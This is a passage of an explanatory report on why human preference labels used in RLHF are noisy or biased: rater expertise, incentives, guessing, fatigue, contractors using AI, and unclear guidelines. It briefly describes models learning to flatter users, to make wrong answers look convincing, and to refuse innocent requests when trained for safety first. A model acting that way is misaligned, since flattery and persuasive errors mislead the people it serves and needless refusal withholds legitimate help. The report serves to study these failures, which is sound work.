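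A simple extension of the formula can represent a rater who is misled by appearances. Let $\Delta q$ be A's advantage in quality and $\Delta s$ its advantage in how convincing it looks:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta q + \gamma\,\Delta s).$$

Suppose A is 2 points better but looks 2 points less convincing. An expert who gives quality a weight of $\beta = 1$ and appearance a weight of $\gamma = 0.2$ chooses A 83% of the time. A novice with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ chooses A 23% of the time, and the majority of five such novices is right 8% of the time. If appearance had no effect on the novices ($\gamma = 0$), each would choose A 60% of the time, and the majority of 25 would be right about 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether raters without expertise are merely unreliable or also share a bias. If they share a bias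 toward convincing answers, training then rewards the model for making wrong answers more convincing.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This alone does not prove a bias, because better answers may really sound more assertive. The crowdworkers' reversed judgement of cautious texts is stronger evidence, because it was found by comparing their impressions with a check of the facts.

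### Experts and other raters compared

Studies use the word "expert" for very different kinds of people. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* reports that human raters were consistent with "domain experts" about 70% of the time. These experts were trained in-house staff, whose labels were compared with those of people hired from the general public. They were not specialists in the subjects of the prompts, which included general knowledge, logic and mathematics.

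The groups preferred opposite answers on only 4.5% of the 209 pairs, or about nine, so in most of the 60 or so disagreements one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie. When the researchers considered only pairs with a clear preference, consistency rose to 77% and opposite preferences to 6.5%. This suggests that on general prompts, training and education affect how finely people distinguish between answers more often than which one they prefer.

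The appendix doesn't establish which group was right. The trained staff agreed with an AI judge more often than the public did, but this comparison covered only 85 of the 209 pairs, and the team had picked those 85 mainly because the two groups disagreed about them. The 20-point gap is therefore weak evidence about typical pairs, and agreement with an AI judge doesn't prove accuracy.

Self-declared expertise does not always make raters more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. A group of local students who spoke English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise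 did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have been more attentive than the crowdworkers, so their higher accuracy was not necessarily due to greater knowledge.

The differences look larger when a task requires raters to notice something that specialists have learned to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people in emotional distress. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: without a special role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. They then measured how much each reply comforted the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

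Both roles made the replies more comforting. As a friend, the model endorsed the user's account more and offered fewer alternative views, while as a therapist it did the reverse. Ordinary raters still found the different versions similarly helpful and desirable. A reward based on their overall preferences would therefore have done little to favor one approach over the other, even though the advice differed in substance.

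Taste explained only part of the raters' difficulty. When Chi and colleagues asked ordinary raters whether a reply endorsed the user's account, the majority recognised only 60% of the instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. These were presumably the clearer instances, since both clinicians had seen them. The ordinary raters were better at ruling the behaviour out, with a specificity of 86%, wrongly reporting it in 14% of the cases where the clinical standard found none.

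Still, this doesn't mean the clinicians' labels should always replace the users'. Someone venting about a bad day may want agreement, and sometimes their account is right. Chi and colleagues argue that endorsement could plausibly make a conflict worse, but they analysed first replies and did not follow what happened to the people afterwards. The study shows that ordinary raters fail to notice a behaviour, but it doesn't show that they choose the more harmful reply.

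Another study of supportive conversations found a similar difference in perception. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that the median expert considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought that such a reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. However, the method favours the experts, because their median verdict determined which conversations were included. The 48% would also rise with a larger crowd, because one dissenting crowdworker is enough to add a conversation to the total.

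Careful readers without specialist training can sometimes do as well as specialists. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared attentive non-experts with the experts who originally labelled a collection of texts. The non-experts differed from the experts no more than from one another. The task was labelling texts, not choosing between two chatbot answers, but the result suggests that expertise adds little when the text contains the necessary information and the rater reads it properly. Expertise should add most when the answer depends on facts outside the text or on signs that only a trained person recognises.

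### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about the correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, subject specialists agreed on 93% of the easier texts, but on only 60% of the texts that language models had labelled differently from one another. Agreement fell by a similar amount among the non-experts and among the models. The second set of texts was therefore harder for all three groups, and replacing ordinary raters with specialists would have left much of the disagreement in place.

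Some disagreement among experts may come from mistakes, since specialists also get tired and have gaps in their knowledge. But two doctors can agree on every medical fact in a pair of answers and still prefer different answers, because one wants a firm warning to see a doctor and the other thinks it would cause needless alarm. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats expert disagreement, like honest differences among ordinary raters, as something to explain rather than a fault to remove from the data.

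Expertise makes a rater more reliable on some aspects of a response than on others. A cardiologist's knowledge is a good reason to trust their judgement about a drug interaction, but a much weaker reason to trust their preference for short answers. An overall preference label combines both, so giving more weight to the cardiologist's labels would improve the medical accuracy of the reward but also shift it towards one person's taste in style.

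Agreement between raters is also a poor test of expertise, because shared mistakes raise it. In the invented example above, two novices would agree about 64% of the time and two experts about 72%, although the experts are right far more often. If the novices shared a stronger bias, they would agree more often than the experts.

### The instruction not to skip

A simple way to account for expertise is to let raters skip prompts they can't judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had ended this practice for contract workers who evaluated its Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarised the report, the earlier guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines reportedly read: "You should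 not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

Raters who didn't know a prompt's field were supposed to assess the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. They could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

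Google told Engadget that its raters also give feedback on style, format and other qualities. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because it asked raters to assess only what they understood. By this account, the ratings were not used directly as rewards, but they could still affect development if Google used the combined results to decide what to improve.

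Google's argument has some merit. A person who knows no chemistry can tell whether a table is readable or whether an answer ignored half of the question. If raters can all skip difficult prompts, those prompts may get too few ratings, and raters may also misjudge their own competence. But the argument depends on the developer keeping the notes with the ratings, so that it can treat a non-chemist's rating as evidence about format but not about chemistry. If it pools the scores without the notes, it can't distinguish a judgment of the layout from a judgment of the science.

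Concerns about the expertise of Google's raters predate this instruction. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that contract workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes, which left little time to look up unfamiliar facts.

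In 2023, Google also began building a team of more qualified "super raters", according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). They had advanced degrees in particular fields and included writers and teachers. Citing WIRED, Goreja adds that more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. According to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, many of them were from this more qualified group, and Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for their employment and working conditions. The reports do not establish that less qualified people took over the work, and it is unclear whether the instruction not to skip still applies.

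## Differences in effort and motivation

A rater may know enough to judge an answer but not make the effort. Checking a drug dose takes minutes, while clicking on the answer that looks better takes seconds, and both produce the same kind of label. Many raters are paid for this work by employers who see the label but not how much care went into it.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal (the AI developer or its staffing firm) pays the agent (the rater) for work that takes effort. Because the principal can't observe that effort, it can't pay for it directly, so the agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like.

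Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, consider preference labels harder to monitor than older kinds of labels. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but careful people can prefer different chatbot answers, so an unusual choice doesn't prove carelessness. Developers also can't easily trace a model's faults to one rater, because they train the model on labels from many people and test it later. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect tired or underqualified raters to save effort if nobody checks their work, even if they have no bad intentions.

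### When care pays

As an invented example, suppose that careful work costs a rater an extra $1 of time per item. The employer checks 5% of items, and careless work raises the chance of failing a check by 35 percentage points. If each failure costs the rater $L$ dollars, care pays only when

$$0.05 \times 0.35 \times L > 1, \qquad \text{so } L > \frac{1}{0.0175} \approx 57.$$

For a rater who earns $20 an hour, $57 is nearly three hours' pay. An employer could hardly deduct that much for one poor label, but it could withhold a bonus or end the contract. Losing the job might cost a rater who depends on it thousands of dollars, but cost one who already plans to leave almost nothing. The same rules can therefore lead some raters to take much more care than others.

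Checking an answer also costs more for raters who know less about the subject, so they have a weaker financial reason to do it. A pharmacist who can check a dose in 30 seconds spends about 17 cents of time, which is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $10. Someone who needs ten minutes to look up the dose spends $3.33 of time, which is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than $190.

Poor checks also weaken the incentive. If the employer compares each label with one expert's choice, careful raters will sometimes fail because their tastes differ from the expert's. If carelessness then raises the failure rate by only 10 percentage points instead of 35, the threshold becomes $200. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that comparison with experts works poorly for preference labels.

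Checking more items gives raters more reason to be careful, but they may still do only as much as they need to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed a rater who receives a bonus for passing a test and can choose any level of effort. Suppose the pass mark is 70 correct answers on 100 checked items. A rater who gets 85% right is almost certain to pass, but would still have a 98% chance at 78%. With 1,000 checked items and a pass mark of 700, the rater could drop to 73% and still have more than a 98% chance. A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, so the rater can safely work closer to the pass mark, and the employer has to raise the mark to keep effort up.

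This makes the test's result less predictable than ordinary statistics would suggest. If the rater's effort were fixed above the pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of checks $n$. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when the rater adjusts effort to the test, the variance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the best bonus scheme that still produces the desired effort. By that formula, going from 100 checks to 400 reduces the variance by a little over half.

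These models assume that raters weigh only money against effort, but many people work carefully out of pride or interest in the work, even when nobody checks. The models are more useful for showing which working conditions discourage careful work than for predicting what a particular person will do.

### Guessing and skimming

In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater judges an item carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If a careful rater would choose A with probability $p$, the chance of a label favouring A is

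$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

Suppose 90% of careful raters would choose response A over response B, but raters are careful on only 60% of items and guess at random on the rest. A then receives 74% of the labels, and the fitted Bradley–Terry score gap between the two responses falls from 2.2 to 1.0.

Like a low reliability $\beta$, guessing weakens a preference without reversing it, but guessing has a larger effect when one answer is obviously better. Even if every careful rater chose A, these raters would choose it only 80% of the time, whereas a person with a moderately low $\beta$ would still nearly always choose a far better answer. Very easy questions can therefore be used to identify raters who guess.

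However, a rater in a hurry probably picks the longer answer, the tidier one or whichever appears on the left, since this is just as quick as choosing at random. A hurried expert can therefore produce the same labels as a novice, including the same systematic errors. The coin-toss model leaves out these errors.

### Predicting the majority

An employer that has no correct answers to check against can compare raters' answers with one another. This gives raters a reason to report what they expect their colleagues to choose.

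Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for matching the label of a random colleague. The rater thinks B is better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. Labeling B honestly earns 3 cents on average, while labeling A earns 7. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority of five independent colleagues, B earns about 1.6 cents on average and A about 8.4. The threat of dismissal for low agreement creates the same incentive without a bonus.

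Raters who are paid for agreement still have a reason to report honestly if their own judgement is the best available clue to what others will choose. That changes once they learn their colleagues' habits. If longer answers usually win, a rater can choose the longer one without reading either, which saves time and improves agreement. If everyone does this, agreement reaches 100%, and no rater can earn more by going back to honest judgements. The labels then record only which answer was longer, even though they score perfectly on agreement, the usual measure of label quality.

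Raters may also have a stake in the outcome. In a model by Hao and Duan, raters misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. Liu, Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which raters mislabel at random to save effort. Paying raters more for their time would not remove the motive to influence the result.

### What contractors describe

On 22 September 2026, 404 Media published Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and felt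 no joy in the job.

The projects also employed contractors to review other contractors' work. One document barred these reviewers from using AI, including Grammarly, and from using AI detectors, which it called unreliable. Reviewers had to look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, but could not tell the people they suspected what had given them away. Most of these signs depend on written comments, so if a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, unusual speed may be the only clue.

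Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for this work. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement and that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects. It also said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms is responsible. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

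A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

Raters who deliberately report the opposite of their judgment do more harm than raters who guess. Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose the better of two answers. If 10% of raters guess instead, the better answer's share of the votes falls to 77%. If that 10% judge carefully and then report the opposite, it falls to 74%, which is twice the loss. Having many raters dilutes the effect of one who reverses their labels, but if only that rater judges a particular pair, there are no other labels to outvote theirs.

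Anonymous accounts like these can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The documents support the contractors' description of the rules, and Mercor's statement confirms that it bans the practice and has a policy of removing people who break the ban. People who agree to speak to a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues, and one contractor's remark that "tons" had been caught among thousands is not a count. Some of those dismissed may have been innocent, because a fluent writer's work can show the same signs as a chatbot's. The fourth contractor's account is not evidence about OpenAI in particular, since the report does not name the companies involved. None of the accounts shows that the behaviour changed a finished model.

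Raters have also complained of conditions that make careful work difficult even for those who want to do it. The Guardian interviewed people who had trained AI systems, and SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that they complained of unclear instructions, little training, short deadlines and medical questions they weren't qualified to assess. SlashGear's writer, who had done similar work through outside firms, also found the time too short for a considered result.

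These interviews have the same selection problem, since many of the people quoted now warn their families against AI. The complaint about time is more plausible because separate reporting on Google's raters described deadlines as short as three minutes. Reading two 350-word answers at 240 words a minute takes almost all of that time and leaves none to check a fact, so a larger bonus would not help a rater with that deadline earn it honestly.

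### How common AI use and guessing are

The available measurements of workers' AI use come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program that classified text as human or synthetic to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

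A later experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of LLM use at around 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. When workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained fewer keywords that carried essential information.

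These estimates are three years old, and chatbots have since become more capable and more widely used. The estimates also don't apply directly to preference labels. A chatbot saves a lot of work on a summary but much less on a choice between two answers, which a careless rater can make with one click. Raters who must explain their choices have more reason to use a chatbot.

If raters use a chatbot to make their comparisons, the usual quality statistics may not reveal it, because raters who consult the same model will tend to agree with one another and may write better reasons than colleagues working alone. The developer would then mistake one model's preferences, including any bias towards its own style, for independent human judgements.

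Random guessing is easier to estimate. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers spotted the misplaced answers more than 97% of the time. A guesser would have spotted them about half the time, so guesses probably made up no more than about 6% of those comparisons. But the mismatch was obvious enough for a skimmer to notice, so the result is weak evidence of how many people read closely. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but such noise can also come from honest disagreement or a lack of knowledge.

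### Fatigue and strain

The same rater may read carefully in the morning and skim by late afternoon. Tiredness could make their judgements more random, or make them rely more on a response's length and layout. To tell which, a developer would have to compare their judgements of similar items early and late in a session, ideally with the items in random order.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over answers that move on to advice. They call a lasting change of this kind a "rater state shift" and propose a way to investigate it. The strain could come from the distressing conversations that raters compare, or from earlier work such as labelling violent material.

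Their calculation shows why such a shift might survive averaging. Let $p_0$ be the usual chance of preferring the more validating answer, $f$ the share of labels that people give under strain, and $\delta$ the change in preference that strain causes. The average preference becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for the validating answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, an even split becomes 53:47, and the fitted score gap changes by only 0.12. But with the weak drift penalty of $\tau = 0.2$ used earlier, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by $e^{0.12/0.2}$, or about 1.8. A policy that would otherwise give both answers equally often would now give the validating one about 65% of the time.

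Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels provide about as much statistical information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation does not increase the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to estimate. Agreement checks within one group could miss the problem because everyone in it works under the same strain.

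All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but present no data from raters. The evidence of strain they review comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. They also focus more on distress than on ordinary fatigue or short deadlines.

Their planned pilot would not settle the question either. It would give 200 prompts to versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from three successive stages of training and look for the predicted pattern of validation. Many other features of the training data could produce that pattern. A direct test needs records of individual raters' choices over time, which AI companies generally keep private. The hypothesis predicts that raters prefer validation more as they are exposed to more distressing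 material. It would lose support if their preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

### Inconsistency among attentive raters

Ghafouri and colleagues state that labels remain inconsistent even among raters who pass attention checks and perform consistently on clear items, and that the inconsistency varies with the wording and subject of a prompt. They therefore reject low effort as the main cause. If it were, removing careless raters would solve most of the problem.

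The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably attention checks identify careful raters. Ghafouri and colleagues make the point in reply to an objection, and their main experiments do not compare people who passed with people who failed. Some checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, are easy to recognise, so a rater can pass them and skim everything else. In an experiment with 90 people, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that mistakes on such checks were a weaker predictor of poor work on other items than mistakes on questions that looked like the rest of the task.

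The PluriHarms ratings better support Ghafouri and colleagues. Only 5% of raters scored the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. Someone who picked both scores at random from the whole scale would put them that far apart about 49% of the time, so random scoring by about 10% of raters would be enough to produce the 5%. It would not explain why 24% scored the two reactor requests that far apart, unless raters paid much less attention to those requests.

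This comparison is rough, because a bored rater who always left the score near zero would look perfectly consistent on harmless questions. But it suggests that much of the inconsistency on harder questions has a cause other than low effort, such as an unsettled opinion or a reaction to particular words. Closer checking and higher pay may get a rater to read both requests properly, but they won't give the rater a settled view of how harmful each one is.

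## Differences in how raters read the organisation's goals

Even a rater with enough knowledge, enough time and settled opinions can judge answers by a different standard from the one the developer intended. Raters rarely speak to the people who decide how a model should behave, so they work from written guidelines, corrections to their earlier work and their own idea of a good answer.

### From the company's aim to the rater's choice

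Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be friendly without flattering people. Someone turns this aim into a written policy and decides, for example, whether praise for a user's business plan counts as friendliness or flattery. Someone else turns the policy into guidelines that list signs for raters to look for, such as exclamation marks and unearned compliments. These are easier to spot than flattery itself, but an answer can flatter without them. Reviewers then correct raters whose work doesn't fit the reviewers' own reading of the guidelines. When the guidelines don't cover an answer, each rater has to guess what the company would want.

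A change early in this chain affects the labels differently from a change at the end. If the guidelines omit an important part of the policy, all the raters will ignore it, and they may agree perfectly on the wrong standard. If individual raters read the same sentence differently, their labels conflict. Reviewers can make the labels of the raters they supervise more consistent with each other but less consistent with those of raters who have a different reviewer.

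There are often several companies between an AI developer and its raters. The Insider reports in *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* that Mercor organises work on one OpenAI project through the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report that Google hires raters through GlobalLogic and Accenture, and previously used Appen. If each firm trains its own people, raters may hear different explanations of the same policy.

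Raters on large projects also have less chance to ask questions. Ouyang and colleagues answered questions from their team of about 40 contractors in a shared chat room. According to International Business Times, an internal document indicates that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, too many for a few researchers to answer this way.

Some contractors don't know which company they are working for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor worker, given the pseudonym Katya, who wrote example prompts, ideal answers and marking criteria. Managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. In a later job, she assessed whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A rater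 who took the product for a language tutor might reward short, simple sentences, while one who took it for a general assistant might think they lacked detail. Katya's experience may not be typical, but it shows that secrecy about a client can deprive raters of information they need.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the problem with a term from psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological traits. Psychometricians distinguish the construct, which is what they want to measure, from the indicator, which is the question or test that measures it. For a developer, the construct might be a particular kind of helpfulness, and the indicator the question "Which answer is more helpful?" Measurement invariance means that the indicator works in the same way for everyone. In symbols,

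$$P(Y \mid \theta, g) = P(Y \mid \theta),$$

where $Y$ is the label, $\theta$ is the rater's opinion of the answers on the intended construct, and $g$ is the group the rater belongs to. Raters with different tastes have different values of $\theta$, which is compatible with invariance. Measurement non-invariance occurs when raters with the same $\theta$ give different labels because they understand the question differently.

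Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they have lost their job. Answer A explains kindly how redundancy pay works. Answer B sympathises and suggests calling a friend. Answer C is a terse checklist of offices to contact, with deadlines. Three raters, each using a different reading of "helpful", might rank the answers as follows.

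| "Helpful" read as | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | A | C | B |
| Supportive | B | A | C |
| Actionable | C | B | A |

Each of these raters could be perfectly self-consistent, giving the same labels if they compared the same answers next month, yet any two of them would agree on only one of the three pairs. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because they form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters were indifferent or guessing, although each has a firm order of preference.

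Repeat tests can't detect this problem because they compare raters only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods, including interviews about how raters understand the criteria and differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether raters who have similar overall scores but belong to different groups answer particular questions differently. This analysis requires several questions about the same quality and a record of who gave each label. The paper's experiments tested consistency, so they do not show how often raters misread the criteria.

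How a developer should respond to disagreement among raters depends on its cause. The developer might give different users different answers if raters value different things, but should first fix the question if raters understand it differently. These causes are hard to separate, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they would want support. Defining "helpful" for raters would correct a misunderstanding, but it could also change the labels of people who understood the question and disagreed with the developer, if they were willing to apply a standard they didn't share. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want raters to set aside their own standards.

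### A rater's own view or the organisation's rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Neither approach is better in general, but a dataset made for one purpose is poorly suited to the other.

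To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal feelings and tried to ignore what others might think. The second set their feelings aside and used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question but received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

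| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rule | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. The 73.9% in the first group is close to the agreement rate in InstructGPT, but the kappa is only 0.20 because these raters chose one of the two labels about 80% of the time. People choosing at random in those proportions would agree on about 67% of posts.

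The third group is the most informative for a developer. Its members knew they were supposed to apply criteria, but they agreed no more than raters giving their personal opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. Asking raters to be objective therefore achieved little without detailed guidelines.

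The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The researchers used only posts on which one of three earlier raters had dissented, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. A yes-or-no decision about a post of at most 140 characters is also much simpler than a comparison of two long answers on any subject. The experiment measured agreement but not accuracy. Some raters may have agreed because the guidelines gave them an easy feature to look for, even if they missed the point of the rule.

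Both approaches have drawbacks. A detailed rule takes expertise to write and time to learn, and it always has gaps. Facebook's guidelines for content moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, according to Röttger and colleagues. A rule also imposes one belief on everyone, although people can read it and object. A survey of opinions avoids imposing one belief, but it may need dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item to represent a population. One study of toxic language collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

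Low agreement suggests a problem when raters are applying a rule, but not when they are giving their own views. Combining those views into one majority label discards the differences that the survey was meant to collect.

### When the project does not say which it wants

Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets fall into an "undesirable middle ground", neither representing people's beliefs nor applying one belief consistently. They reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and judged that two did not clearly follow either approach and another four followed one only moderately.

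An invented example shows why a mixture is hard to interpret. Suppose that the company's rule favours answer A, but only 30% of people personally prefer it. If a share $m$ of the raters apply the rule and the others give their own view, the share of labels favouring A is

$$m + 0.3(1-m).$$

If half the raters apply the rule, A gets 65% of the labels, which matches neither the company's verdict nor public opinion. If the share of raters who apply it rises to 80%, perhaps because a new staffing firm trains people more thoroughly, A gets 86%. The fitted Bradley–Terry gap rises from 0.6 to 1.8, although neither the answers nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. If only 20% apply the rule, A gets 44% and loses.

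Anthropic's 2022 project was closer to a survey of opinions, because it let raters interpret helpfulness as they saw fit. But Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers "poor". That judgement suits raters who are applying a rule, but if the aim was to learn what different people find helpful, a rater who disagreed with the researchers had not necessarily made a mistake. Bai and colleagues then pooled the labels into one reward, which hides the variety they had hoped to capture.

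### How InstructGPT's instructions changed

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters a more definite rule, but changed it during the project. Ouyang and colleagues explain in their paper's appendix that the instructions changed as they gave raters feedback, revised the list of features to record for each answer and better understood what they wanted to measure. They also corrected confusing or inconsistent passages.

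The most important change, mentioned earlier, was the deliberate move from prioritising helpfulness in the training labels to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The researchers left this conflict for later work because a model that puts safety first has to refuse some requests. Different products might need different limits, and a model trained to refuse might start turning down innocent requests.

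The evaluation instructions included an exception that allowed raters to favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Suppose one summary of an article covers every main point but gets a date wrong, while another is accurate but omits half the article. Two raters can both follow the instructions and still disagree, because one may consider the wrong date a slight error and choose the first summary, while the other may consider it serious and choose the second.

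The second rater might also have chosen the first summary when labelling training data, because the instructions at that stage put helpfulness first. The policy would then learn to produce summaries that this rater later marks down. A repeat test that mixed labels from both stages would count the rater as inconsistent, although only the instructions had changed. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many labels would have differed under the two sets of instructions.

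The instructions told raters to use their best judgement and, in borderline cases, to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That question brings raters' own views back into a rule-based task where the rules are least clear.

OpenAI tried to select raters whose judgement resembled its own, using a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' labels, both in ranking answers and in recognising sensitive content. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgement to more examples than the designers could label themselves. In a similar approach, earlier RLHF researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. Such examples can communicate preferences that are hard to put into words, but raters may still draw different lessons from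 them. If the researchers chose a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one, one rater may conclude that they value accuracy and another that they like short answers.

OpenAI's raters at first recorded whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These leave less to interpretation but don't cover every kind of harm.

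The raters who answered a voluntary survey thought the instructions were clear. Of the 19 respondents, 11 strongly agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do, and the other eight agreed. But about half the workforce didn't respond, and raters who all find the instructions clear may still understand them differently. In the example of the lost job, all three raters might say they knew exactly what "helpful" meant.

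### Project Lily and "appropriately warm" answers

The same difficulty appears in OpenAI's Project Lily, which Cox described on 14 September 2026. Hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what they think each user wants, and then rate and criticise several answers to each prompt. Some prompts come with a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include personal details and a location, so raters have more information for some prompts than for others.

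The written summary could help OpenAI find the cause of a disagreement. If two raters give opposite ratings and describe the user's aim differently, they have probably read the request differently. If their descriptions match, they more likely differ in how they judge the answers. The leaked material does not show whether OpenAI uses the summaries this way.

One guide asks for writing that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to International Business Times's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's investigation, the project also aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear). The contractors score answers from 1 to 7 and are supposed to encourage more restrained, professional language and fewer emojis.

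A contractor can follow all of these instructions and still have to decide where warmth ends and sycophancy begins, because the word "appropriately" implies a limit without specifying it. Suppose someone says they argued with their sister and asks whether they were right to leave the family dinner. One answer begins by agreeing that leaving took courage. Another acknowledges that the evening sounds painful and asks what happened before the argument. One rater might find the first answer warm and the second evasive, while another might find the first sycophantic and the second suitably kind.

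Other parts of the guidelines are more precise. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that ChatGPT may say it found information, but may not claim to know what an experience is like. Raters can check this rule by reading the answer, and their personal taste hardly matters. Cox quotes only short passages from the guides, so the full documents may contain examples that clarify what "appropriately warm" means.

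Accurate help is also one of the guide's goals, but according to Tom's Hardware, the contractors do not check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, accuracy has only a limited effect on the scores, and a fluent answer with a less obvious error could still get a 6 or a 7. OpenAI may check facts elsewhere.

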